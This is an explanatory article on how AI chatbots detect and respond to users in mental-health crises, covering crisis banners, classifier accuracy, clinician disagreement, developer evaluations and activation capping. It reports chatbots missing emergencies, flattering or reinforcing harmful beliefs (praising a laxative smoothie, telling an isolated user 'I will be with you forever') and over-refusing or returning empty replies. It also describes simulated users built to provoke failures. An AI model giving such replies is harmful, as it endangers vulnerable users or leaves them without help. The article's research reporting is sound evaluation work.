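A product's safeguard can fail even if its model recognises crises in benchmarks. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenAI's consumer health tool, launched in January 2026. The tool has a banner that links to 988, the American crisis line. The researchers wrote 14 descriptions of patients with suicidal thoughts and submitted each in 16 variants, which changed details such as race and sex. The banner appeared for four of the descriptions, but never in the 160 attempts with the other ten.

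A 27-year-old patient had thought about taking a lot of pills. When the description gave only his symptoms, the banner appeared all 16 times. When it also included normal laboratory results, the banner never appeared, although the results have no bearing on whether he might take the pills. The banner also appeared more reliably for a patient who had not worked out a method than for patients who had, which is roughly the opposite of what a clinician would want.

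OpenAI told Medical Brief that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that the company continuously updates the model. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the design of such tests affects the failures they find, and Ramaswamy and colleagues forced the tool to choose one of four levels of urgency. Both are fair criticisms of the study's general findings on triage, but they do not explain why a normal blood count would stop a suicide banner from appearing.

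Rein and colleagues found a similar error in one model's filter, which returned an empty reply to 34.2% of conversations in which the person was growing more agitated, but to only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide.

Alerts to parents have done no better in outside tests. Common Sense Media's supposed 13-year-old was not the only test user for whom no alert arrived. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which the group published in October 2026, reports that testers talked explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no alert arrived. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) gives the wider count in its title and adds that OpenAI disputes the findings. The recall rate can't be calculated from that count, since some prompts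 may not have called for an alert.

### The limit set by human disagreement

Every error rate measures how often a system's answer differs from somebody's judgement, and experts often disagree with each other. The studies asked them different questions, so the percentages below are not directly comparable.

| Source | What the experts judged | How often two experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | whether a model's reply was desirable | 71–77% |
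| Rein and colleagues | whether a reply met the criteria for recognising a crisis | 75.1% |
| Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues | which of seven labels fits a message | about 66% |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | which of four levels of urgency fits a case | 63.1% |

A simple model shows how disagreement between clinicians affects measured accuracy. Suppose a yes-or-no question has a true answer, and each clinician finds it with probability a, independently of the others. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability a² + (1 − a)². If they agree 74% of the time, in the middle of OpenAI's range, a is about 85%. A perfect classifier scored against a single clinician would then appear wrong about 15% of the time. The majority view of three such clinicians would be right about 94% of the time, so a panel provides better labels. A developer that reports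 97% accuracy against one person's labels is reporting how often its classifier agrees with that person, including when that person is wrong.

OpenAI's clinicians rated replies rather than deciding whether users were in danger, so their figure provides little direct evidence about detection. The disagreement in *DistressBench* also came partly from the question, since some clinicians wanted a reply to name the distress, while others accepted one that showed understanding implicitly.

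Experts disagree most about users in the middle of the severity scale. In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, clinicians agreed more on routine cases and emergencies than on those in between, which the chatbots also handled worst. In *Between Help and Harm*, when one expert called a message an anxiety crisis, another called it no crisis about half the time, but experts seldom confused suicidal ideation with anything else. Expert judgment therefore provides a reasonably firm standard for a classifier that detects explicit suicidal statements, but not for one that detects people who are "struggling".

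Experts find it even harder to say when a conversation shifted. Rein and colleagues asked clinicians to label conversations turn by turn, but the clinicians' agreement was so close to chance that the researchers withdrew the measure. This is a problem for any system that switches models at a particular message, because experts may not agree on which message that should be.

### Attachment, company and therapy

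Whether someone is using an assistant as a therapist or a companion is less definite than whether they are in crisis, which has a right answer even if nobody in the conversation can be sure of it. People usually know best why they are talking to an assistant, but they may not have a single purpose, and they may describe it differently from an outside reader. In the Elon survey, some people counted as companion users called AI just a tool, and neither they nor the pollsters were necessarily mistaken.

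A developer can still build a consistent classifier for companionship use by defining the term and checking whether trained readers apply the definition in the same way. But their agreement cannot show that the definition identifies the people who would want, or benefit from, different treatment.

Emotional reliance is even harder to infer. OpenAI looks for signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. Judging that expense requires knowing what the person's life would be like without the chats, which a transcript doesn't show. Someone who is housebound after an operation may talk to ChatGPT every night without neglecting anyone, while another user may cancel on friends three weekends running and never mention it. OpenAI's 0.15% is best read as the share of users whose conversations look like reliance, since the company can't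 observe the rest of their lives.

Better evidence would have to come from outside the chats. Researchers could, for example, ask users about their friendships and obligations over several months and compare the answers with the classifier's labels.

### Whom the systems misread

There is little evidence on demographic groups. Rein and colleagues found almost no difference between simulated users under 18 and adults, with average scores of 70.7% and 71.0% for the whole reply. Only two of the 25 models had a significant gap, and both did slightly better with adults. *Large language models for late-life depression* reports that ChatGPT recognised all the warning signs in 80% of the relevant responses, Gemini in 70% and the Chinese assistant Doubao in 57%. The study had no younger comparison group, so it cannot show whether age caused the misses.

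Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of 17.0% of cases with Black patients and 14.3% of those with white patients. The difference was not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a gap of up to 8 points in one direction or 14 in the other. Most of the cases involved physical illnesses, so the figures provide little evidence about psychiatric crises.

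There is better evidence that systems miss people in danger who don't fit the standard picture of a suicidal person. Weilnhammer and colleagues read the reasons chatbots gave for underrating emergencies. These often mentioned that the person had severely declined or could no longer keep themselves safe, but the chatbots still gave a less urgent answer because the person had expressed no active suicidal intent and was not violent. People in a manic or psychotic state are also easy to miss, because they may not think they are ill and may want to discuss a business plan they think is brilliant or neighbours they believe are spying on them.

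Much less research covers people whom systems wrongly flag. A useful test would include crime writers, nurses, bereaved people and people who often joke about death, and would count how often the classifier flagged each group. It would also need to cover many languages, whereas *DistressBench* is only in English. Even conversations with suicidal users are scarce in the standard tests. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found suicidal ideation in 73 queries, or 0.39% of those in the health benchmarks it examined, and only nine of the 73 came from conversational benchmarks.

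### What developers publish

No major developer appears to publish both precision and recall for the crisis classifiers it runs on live conversations. OpenAI explains the trade-off between the two but does not say how its own system balances them. Responding to Transluce's findings, Anthropic mentioned its crisis classifiers to Axios but gave no error rates. Google said in its statement that Gemini continues to improve.

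Recall is hard to measure because the missed messages are rare among those the classifier did not flag. In the earlier example, it misses 50 suicidal messages among nearly 990,000 unflagged ones, so reviewers sampling at random would have to read about 200,000 private messages to find ten of them. Developers can reduce that number by sampling messages that scored just below the threshold, but this will not find the suicidal messages that the classifier scored as harmless.

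Precision is much easier to estimate. A developer could have several clinicians read each of 1,000 randomly chosen flags in context, which would give a figure accurate to within about three percentage points, not counting disagreements among the clinicians. It could do this separately for banners, model switches and alerts to relatives, and publish the results without revealing how to evade the classifier.

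## What changes after detection, and whether it helps

Detecting a possible crisis helps only if the system acts on it. Someone who types "I can't do this any more" after weeks of talk about depression might get a gentler reply, a helpline number or, in the most extreme case, a call from a relative the system has alerted. Developers can show that their models respond better to people in distress than they used to, but they have much less evidence that those people are better off afterwards.

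### What the system can do

Google added two forms of crisis support to Gemini in April 2026, described in *An update on our mental health work*. A module headed "Help is available" appears when someone may need information about mental health, and a "one-touch" panel connects people to a hotline when a conversation suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. OpenAI and Anthropic already had comparable features, and OpenAI has also introduced stronger measures. The table lists the main changes now in use, roughly from mildest to strongest.

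| Change | Examples |
|---|---|
| Tone | ChatGPT encourages people who seem too attached to it to see others |
| Direct question | Anthropic tests whether Claude asks what an unclear message means |
| Referral in the reply | ChatGPT and Claude suggest helplines, professionals or friends |
| Banner or button | Claude's helpline banner, Gemini's module and hotline panel |
| Break reminder | ChatGPT, during long sessions |
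| Withheld details | ChatGPT and Claude, when someone in crisis asks about methods |
| Different model | ChatGPT's safety routing |
| Human review | OpenAI, before it alerts a trusted contact |
| Contact with a third party | OpenAI, to trusted contacts, parents or the police |

Even a change of tone can affect someone who uses the assistant for company. In an example that OpenAI published, a user says they would rather talk to AI than to real people. ChatGPT thanks them, explains that it is there to add to what people give them, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. Some users would find that reply kind, while others would take it as a polite rejection.

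Users can dismiss Claude's banner, but Tolomia (2026), in *Google is putting a crisis hotline inside its Gemini AI chatbot*, reports that Gemini's hotline card stays on screen once someone has used it. Anthropic also offers a safety plan, a short personal guide to warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. Users can make one in about five minutes on the website of Koko, a non-profit that receives no information from their conversations with Claude. A plan could suit someone who is frightened by their own thoughts but doesn't want to ring a stranger.

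A break reminder depends on the length of the session, so the system doesn't have to guess what the conversation is for. Withholding details requires the system to judge danger, and it can be too lenient. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes let through content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious it was.

### OpenAI's results from October 2025

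In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, and measured the effect in three ways. It estimated how often replies in live traffic broke its own guidelines, compared with the version of GPT-5 from August. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations, comparing the new model with the older GPT-4o. Finally, an automated grader scored the new and previous versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. OpenAI reported these results:

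| Area | Fall in undesired replies, live traffic | Fall in undesired replies, clinicians' comparison with GPT-4o | Replies that met the guidelines, automated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% (677 replies) | 27% before, 92% after |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (630 replies) | 77% before, 91% after |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% (507 replies) | 50% before, 97% after |

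The live-traffic figures show that ChatGPT followed OpenAI's rules more often. The clinicians' comparison is better evidence that the replies improved, because it relied on professional judgement, but it used a different, older baseline, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly. The clinicians' comparison also leaves the remaining failure rate unknown. If GPT-4o had given undesired answers in half of the psychosis conversations, a 39% fall would still leave them in about 30%.

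OpenAI chose its test cases because they were likely to produce bad replies, so a 30% failure rate on them would not mean that 30% of ordinary conversations about psychosis go wrong. Suppose that 2% of real conversations about self-harm are as hard as the test, and that the model fails 9% of those but only 0.5% of the rest. It would then fail about 0.7% of the time overall, compared with 9% on the test. These shares are invented, and the real ones could be better or worse.

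Hard tests can exaggerate improvement too. If a developer collects cases that an old model got wrong, a new model will probably do better on them even if it is no better overall, because it gets different cases wrong.

OpenAI's measured reliability depends heavily on which cases it tests. In October 2025 it estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a new set of challenging long conversations. Yet the gains it reported in May 2026, when it introduced safety summaries, imply that ChatGPT had been failing at least a third of the long self-harm tests used then. The later test was probably harder, since ChatGPT is unlikely to have become that much worse in seven months.

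### Recognising distress and then helping

*DistressBench*, a benchmark Scale AI published in October 2026, separates recognising a crisis from responding well to it. Its clinicians weighted their criteria by importance, and three language models judged whether each reply met them. The median model met 71.4% of the weighted criteria, and the best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4%.

Models were better at avoiding bad behaviour than at actively helping. The median model met 98.2% of the criteria on not moralising and 94.5% of those on not saying anything harmful, but only 70.3% of those on practical resources and 46.0% of those on calming the situation. Scores barely changed when the danger was more urgent, averaging 70.0% when the simulated user was planning self-harm and 71.9% when they were acting on it.

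Models met every criterion for recognising the crisis in 36,337 scored conversations. The benchmark's best-known figure is that in 35.3% of those, they then missed at least one step that the clinicians wanted towards getting help, such as naming a particular crisis service. Nix (2026) writes in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* that chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources", which makes the failure sound more complete than it was. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missed step and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. The other 5.5% offered no route, which works out at about 2% of all the conversations in which the model had recognised the crisis.

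Some of the missed steps may not matter much. The benchmark scores only the last reply, and in 21% of the longer conversations with a missed step, the model had offered a way to get help in an earlier reply but not in the last one. A person who has just received a helpline number may not want it again two messages later.

Longer replies also tended to score higher. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 across all the models, and fell from first place to seventh after a simple adjustment for length. That adjustment may be too harsh, since a safety plan takes up space, but a frightened person may not read such a long reply.

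Rein and colleagues ran another experiment that helps explain why models leave things out. They showed 22 of the models pairs of replies, in which one reply, written earlier by the same model, failed a criterion and the other met it. The models first chose the better reply without seeing the criterion, then saw it and identified which reply met it. In 85% of the failures, weighted by importance, the model correctly identified the reply that met the criterion but had not chosen it as the better one. When the failed reply had left out a resource, 39.4% of the models' written explanations defended the omission. So detection is often adequate, but the developer still has to decide what a good reply should contain.

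A clinician-scored benchmark from mpathic, a Seattle company that tests models for AI developers, supports the same conclusion. Leading models generally avoided harm but did not respond adequately in a real crisis, according to GeekWire. They did worst on eating disorders, where the danger can look like ordinary dieting. When one user mentioned adding a laxative to a protein smoothie, the model called it a "smart mom move" and asked for the brand.

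### The audit of 810 conversations

A benchmark with fixed messages can't show how a chatbot responds when a user persists. Some of the researchers behind the test of psychiatric triage therefore used one AI model to play a user and talk to another. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave the simulated user one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as seeking validation for a belief, becoming dependent on the chatbot or getting help with something risky. They ran all 30 combinations three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations.

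The simulated user had instructions to provoke a safety failure, and each conversation ended when it succeeded or after ten exchanges. Another model scored the chatbot's behaviour from 1 (nothing concerning) to 10 (clearly harmful). Scores were highest for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with OCD. They rose as the conversations went on and were much lower when the simulated user was psychologically healthy.

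These differences are the audit's best argument for paying attention to who is asking. Reassurance might calm a healthy person before an exam, but a person with OCD may come back for it twenty times, and each answer can help keep the compulsion going. The researchers call this a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop, in which the chatbot's usual supportive responses reinforce the problem.

To see whether a small change could interrupt such a loop, Weilnhammer and colleagues took the first reply in each conversation that scored at least 7, replaced it with a safer version, and let the conversation continue. Later replies scored roughly 0.4 points lower than in the original conversations, and the benefit showed no significant decline over the next five exchanges. The effect is real but small on a ten-point scale, so one good reply is unlikely to put right a conversation that has already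 gone badly wrong.

Newer models were generally safer than their predecessors, except for xAI's Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02. Claude models had also played the user and done the scoring, so the researchers repeated the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Sonnet's score rose to 1.9 but was still the lowest.

The audit does not measure how often real conversations go wrong, because its simulated users were trying to make the chatbots fail. It also tested the models without the banners, routing and other safeguards that consumer products add, and all nine models are now at least a year old. The automated scores are reasonably trustworthy by the standards of the field. They correlated with individual clinicians' ratings at 0.49, slightly higher than the correlation between clinicians (0.41), though neither figure is high.

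### Does knowing the user's circumstances make advice safer?

If someone asks whether to leave a partner of five years whom they still love, the best answer for a settled 40-year-old may be wrong for an anxious 23-year-old with nowhere else to live. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) measured how much such details help. Its benchmark, PENGUIN, contains 14,000 scenarios about matters such as health, money and relationships. Six models answered with and without a profile of up to ten facts about the user, including age, job, health and emotional state. With the profile, the average safety rating rose from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5.

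The rating combines sensitivity to risk, empathy and how well the reply fits the particular user. A model that knows nothing about the user can hardly score well on fit, so part of the gain comes from how the benchmark defines safety. Wu and colleagues also found a practical way to get much of the benefit, using a system that chooses which facts to ask for and stops when it has enough. It asked 2.7 questions on average and improved safety ratings by up to 31.6%.

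In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro general questions about health and money. An AI judge rated the safety of the same answers for a generic user and for specific people whose profiles were written by healthcare or finance professionals, so only the judge's information about the user changed. For highly vulnerable people, the ratings fell from safe (5 out of 7) to somewhat unsafe (3 out of 7). For people with few vulnerabilities, they stayed the same or rose.

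Kempermann and colleagues then put up to five facts about the person into the question. For highly vulnerable people, the rating rose from 3 to almost 4, leaving a gap of about one point. The exact numbers may be inaccurate because no human experts checked the judge's ratings. On health questions, the five facts people said they were most likely to mention overlapped almost entirely with the five that professionals considered most relevant, which is encouraging for anyone who would rather ask users about themselves than infer things about them.

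Having the information doesn't guarantee that a model will use it well. In *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025), models received a profile of the user and still did badly at judging what was unsafe for that person. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 32.2 out of 100. Those models are old, but the problem persists in some newer ones. In *P-ContextBench*, Brown, Bari and colleagues (2026) found in October that inexpensive leading models were less than 60% accurate at following changes in a person's life over time, inferring broader patterns from them and deciding which actions the person's circumstances ruled out. Harmless personal history can even lead a model to treat a harmful request as legitimate, according to *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026).

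PENGUIN and *Safe for Whom?* both used user profiles that were correct by design. Their results therefore show how much it helps to know someone's circumstances, and guessing them can help at most that much. If an assistant wrongly infers that a user is depressed, it may give worse advice about leaving a partner than if it had assumed nothing. Asking the user a few questions avoids much of that risk, and the user can decline to answer.

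### Trials of warmer and cooler assistants

For companionship use, the main question is how warm the assistant should be. A single conversation can reduce loneliness. In the last experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who had just talked to an AI companion reported average loneliness of 25.6, compared with 36.9 in a control group, a small-to-medium effect. But people who use a chatbot for company come back to it, so the effects of repeated use matter too. Two trials have followed participants for four weeks.

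In the first trial, Fang, Liu and colleagues at OpenAI and MIT asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

The second study, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, varied warmth more precisely. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a version of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday. They adjusted the model's internal activations to make it more or less relationship-seeking, meaning more or less likely to joke, express feelings, talk about itself and show an interest in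 its bond with the user. A separate group of 1,506 people talked to the model only once.

| | Fang and colleagues | Kirk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | voice with text | relationship-seeking with relationship-avoiding |
| Loneliness | slightly lower with voice (coefficients of −0.03 and −0.04) | no detectable effect on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection |
| Dependence or attachment | slightly lower with voice (−0.11 for engaging, −0.07 for neutral) | more distress when conversations ended (+6 points out of 100) |

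The trials appear to disagree, since the engaging voice went with slightly less dependence and the relationship-seeking model with more attachment. Kirk and colleagues provide the better test of warmth because they varied only the chatbot's manner, while Fang and colleagues changed the medium too. Fang and colleagues also adjusted their results for time spent chatting, although the engaging voice itself made people chat for longer (about six minutes a day, compared with just over four for text). If extra time increases dependence, that adjustment leaves out part of the harm.

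In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who chatted for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. This is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to chat, and people who were becoming lonelier may have chatted more. The researchers did assign the topic, and personal conversations slightly raised loneliness and slightly lowered dependence compared with freely chosen topics. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using it.

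Kirk and colleagues found that warmth became less appealing over time while people's attachment grew. People rated relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones at the first session, but 4 points more by the twentieth. The warmer models produced no detectable improvement in emotional health over the month. About 23% of all participants liked the AI less over time but were increasingly sad when conversations ended, a pattern the researchers describe as a signal of dependency. They estimated that one additional person would develop this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When the conversations were also about emotional matters, the figure was one in 11.

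This pattern falls well short of a clinical diagnosis, and five to ten minutes a day is light use. But the finding matters for ordinary assistants because attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to that level. It gives developers a reason to reduce some relationship-seeking behaviour, such as a model's claims to have feelings or a life of its own. The trial does not support making a model colder once a user becomes lonely, because it kept participants on the same kind of model throughout and did not test a switch.

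### The cost of overreacting

Overreaction can mean refusing a reasonable request, referring someone to help they don't need, or ending a conversation that was helping. Refusal seems to be rare in the simplest cases. In Anthropic's tests of single messages about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of benign requests, or about one in 1,300. But the messages were invented, and the refusal rate doesn't show how many of the other answers were too cautious to be useful.

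Longer conversations are more difficult. Anthropic tests whether Claude can offer resources in them without being overbearing, and without refusing or revealing too much. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of these scenarios, up from 56% for Opus 4.1, but the score doesn't show how many of the remaining failures were overreactions. Common Sense Media assessed Claude's suitability for teenagers and concluded that a general-purpose assistant can't reliably judge when to inform, listen or refer someone elsewhere. Reliability is a demanding standard, and human helpers misjudge this too, but a teenager who wanted to be heard may not try again if they are given a list of phone numbers.

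Anthropic has direct evidence of a trade-off between too much agreement and too much pushback. It gave newer models old conversations in which Claude might have been too agreeable, and checked whether they changed course. Haiku 4.5 changed course appropriately 37% of the time and Opus 4.5 did so 10% of the time. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which could feel excessive to the user in testing. It reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5, and thinks the reduction probably explains the lower score. A developer that wants an assistant to challenge people in therapy-like use will therefore annoy some of them, including some who were right.

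Needless referrals also affect the services that receive them. When chatbots erred in the study of psychiatric triage, they mostly overestimated the urgency, and a banner shown to millions of people could generate many calls even if very few respond. Anthropic warns on its help page that callers may have to wait when demand is high, and Google has committed $30 million over three years to help crisis hotlines expand. But helplines welcome people who are only stressed or lonely, so a call from someone in no danger is not necessarily wasted.

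The clearest evidence of conversations being cut short comes from *DistressBench*, where a filter returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations overall. A benchmark that rewards refusal would score an empty reply as safe, even though a person who had just asked for help would get no response.

A cold manner can upset people even when the assistant doesn't refuse anything. At the end of their trial, Kirk and colleagues let participants say goodbye to the AI. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings. These people had never known the model to be warm. Someone who has chatted to a friendly assistant every night for three months may be more upset if it turns formal one evening.

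## Keeping behaviour the same across uses

An assistant that keeps the same manner whatever use it infers won't become colder towards someone because of that inference. Its behaviour is also easier for users to learn. Someone who wonders what would happen if they mentioned suicidal thoughts can ask a friend who once did, and the answer will probably hold for them too. If the assistant's behaviour depends on inferred use, the friend's experience is a poor guide, because the system may have classed the friend differently. Some users start with mistaken expectations. One participant in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reasoned that if Google knows a lot, AI should know everything about mental health. Both the users and the mental health professionals in that study wanted developers to explain the assistant's limits early, before it refused a request.

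Consistency also means that no classifier decides how to treat someone. Suicidal messages are so rare that most of the people even a good classifier flagged might not be suicidal. An assistant without a classifier can still misread a message, but that mistake affects one reply and the user can correct it in their next message, while a wrong label may affect everything that follows.

Finally, outsiders can test whether an assistant keeps to a single standard. A researcher can ask it the same question while posing as a programmer, a lonely regular user and someone going through a divorce, and count any difference in the facts it gives as a fault. If the developer designed the assistant to adapt, the developer can always reply that it intended the difference.

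Testers don't always get the same product as users. Anthropic's *System prompts* page gives one version of Claude's standing instructions, which applies to some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use versions that Anthropic doesn't publish, and software that reaches Claude through the company's programming interface doesn't get updates to these instructions. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with the problem by changing the instructions on its own site. Anyone testing Fable 5 through the programming interface would have missed that change.

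A standard can also change from one version to the next. Simon Willison, a programmer who tracks Anthropic's published prompts, lists the September changes in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026). Anthropic had dropped explicit rules against thanking people for reaching out and against inviting them to keep talking, both meant to discourage dependence. The new prompt applies to everybody, but a lonely user might notice the difference within a week.

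### What has to stay the same

"Behaviour" covers too many things for all of them to stay the same. Suppose three people ask whether they can get by on four hours' sleep a night.

The first user is a programmer with a deadline on Friday. A good answer says briefly that most adults need at least seven hours of sleep, that tired people write bugs, and that nobody should drive home after a night of too little sleep. The second user talks to the assistant every evening for company. The assistant should give them the same facts and ask what is keeping them up. If it is the chats, the assistant should suggest stopping for the night.

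The third resembles an example that OpenAI gave in August 2025. After two nights without sleep, a user enthusiastically says they have realised they are invincible and can drive around the clock. Feeling no need for sleep can be a sign of mania, so the reply should tell the user plainly and urgently not to drive, to rest, and to speak to a doctor that day. OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT might miss the danger or take the message as play, and could reinforce the belief just by responding with curiosity.

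The three replies differ in length, warmth and urgency, but they give the same facts about sleep and reflect the same values. In each one, the assistant tells the truth, puts the person's health first and doesn't try to prolong the conversation. Its tone can vary a lot within those limits.

Anthropic takes much the same view in Claude's constitution, published in January 2026, which describes the character it wants Claude to have. Claude may adapt its tone and style to the setting, and may play a part if asked, but its underlying values and personality should stay constant, like a good actor's. Anthropic's standing instructions to Claude have also moved in this direction. In a 2025 prompt, the company asked for a warm, natural tone in casual, emotional or advice-driven conversations. In the September 2026 prompt (*System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026), it asks for warmth everywhere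 and varies smaller things, such as having Claude avoid headings and bullet points in emotional chats because they would make it sound formal.

Permissions are harder to settle. Under the same prompt, a tourist can learn the height of a bridge, but if someone mentions emotional distress and then asks about bridges, tall buildings or medications, Claude should withhold the information and talk about the distress. This is still one standard, because Anthropic has published the rule and it depends on something the person has said, so a tester can enter the same words and see how the response changes.

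Another instruction in the prompt is much harder to test. Anthropic tells Claude that saying less is safer if a conversation "feels risky or off". Outsiders cannot predict when a conversation will feel off, and a user who starts getting curt replies cannot tell why.

### Shifts that nobody designed

A model can behave inconsistently even when its developer has written a single standard for it. In May 2026 Fortune (2026) looked into why Claude had been telling users to go to sleep. One suggestion was that Claude used phrases like "good night" when a conversation had nearly filled its context window, the amount of text it can refer to at once. This was a guess, and a firm answer would need research by Anthropic.

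Earlier messages can change an assistant's advice in ways that are hard to predict. *Please Reach Out* (2026) simulated users who first described a situation suggesting depression or anxiety and then disclosed a symptom. The researchers expected the first message to increase referrals to professional help, but often it made no significant difference. In several cases referrals increased, mostly those to mental health services and helplines, and in others they decreased, mostly those to general healthcare.

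In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of such shifts inside the models. The team, which included researchers at Anthropic, studied three models with public weights: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Some directions in the space of possible activations correspond to recognisable traits, and the researchers tried to find the one that corresponds to behaving like an assistant.

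The researchers had each model play 275 characters, among them a consultant, a jester and a ghost. Every character answered the same 240 questions under five different instructions, which made 1,200 answers per character. The researchers averaged the model's activations across the answers in which it had taken on the part, and separately across answers it gave as the ordinary assistant. They then subtracted the average for all the characters from the average for the assistant. The result is a direction, the assistant axis, with the usual helpful assistant near one end and ghosts, hermits and bards towards the other. As a check, they separately analysed how the characters differed from one another, and in all three models the largest difference lay along a similar direction.

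Lu and colleagues could then measure where any reply fell on the axis. They had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant end when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. The pattern was the same for all three models, whichever AI played the user.

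The drift seems to depend more on what users say than on how long the conversation lasts. The content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Confessions of vulnerability moved the model away from the assistant end, while practical questions kept it there or brought it back. Lu and colleagues conclude that training ties a model only loosely to the assistant character. Another plausible reason (a guess, not one of their findings) is that in the human writing that models learn from, the person who hears a painful confession is usually a friend or lover and seldom an assistant.

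A character can be far from the assistant end without being harmful. An angel and a demon are about equally far away, but only the demon gives much bad advice. Still, across many characters, the further a model had moved from the assistant end, the more often it answered a harmful question on the next turn, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. In one simulated conversation, Qwen told a user who was cutting off everyone else, "I will be with you forever". In another, Llama endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind.

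To limit the movement, Lu and colleagues set a floor under the model's position on the axis, a method they call activation capping. If h is the list of activations at a layer, v the axis and τ the floor, the method replaces h with

h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position on the axis. If the position is at or above the floor, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If the floor is 5 and the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the method adds 2 units of v to bring the position up to 5. The researchers applied this at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, and set the floor near the assistant's typical position.

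Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that pushed the model to adopt a harmful character, without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability, including one of emotional intelligence. When the researchers replayed the two troubling conversations with capping, Qwen's replies still comforted the user but suggested contact with other people, and Llama's replies treated the suicidal remarks as signs of serious distress.

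However, the 60% figure comes from deliberate attempts to break the model, and the evidence for therapy-like use is a handful of replayed conversations with simulated users. The models tested were neither the most capable available nor trained to reason at length, and Lu and colleagues regard using the method in a real product as an open problem. The method is attractive because it applies the same floor to every conversation. It needs no classifier to identify lonely users, and the model can remain kind.

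### Long conversations and sudden corrections

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly offer a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned their intent, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. People who use an assistant for therapy or company tend to have long conversations, so the safeguards were least reliable for some of the people most likely to need them. OpenAI has since said that ChatGPT is now better at recognising subtle warning signs across long conversations.

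Claude's test scores show a similar gap. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that Anthropic considered clearly risky, compared with 86% in longer scenarios, although those also tested other skills.

Anthropic tried to deal with the problem by repeating its instructions. According to The Asia Business Daily's *After a 5-Hour Chat with ChatGPT*, the company announced on 6 August 2025 that it had told Claude to point out flaws in users' theories and to avoid reinforcing beliefs that seemed to come from mania or psychosis. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour, gave the reason in an article summarised by Longreads (2025): in a long conversation, a chatbot can have trouble recognising that its replies have become absurd. In long chats, Anthropic also began adding a "long conversation reminder" to the end of the user's message. The reminder repeated the instructions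 about theories and mental health, and told Claude not to open a reply by praising the user's idea.

Some users experienced this as a change of personality. Fitzgerald, in *The Long Conversation Problem*, describes Claude turning from collaborator to critic partway through a project. Users could also read the reminder in Claude's displayed reasoning, and learned that Anthropic had asked Claude to look out for signs of psychosis. One user complained that every long conversation had turned into a discussion of the reminders. Fitzgerald writes as an angry critic and reports complaints without figures, so his article doesn't show how many people noticed or minded.

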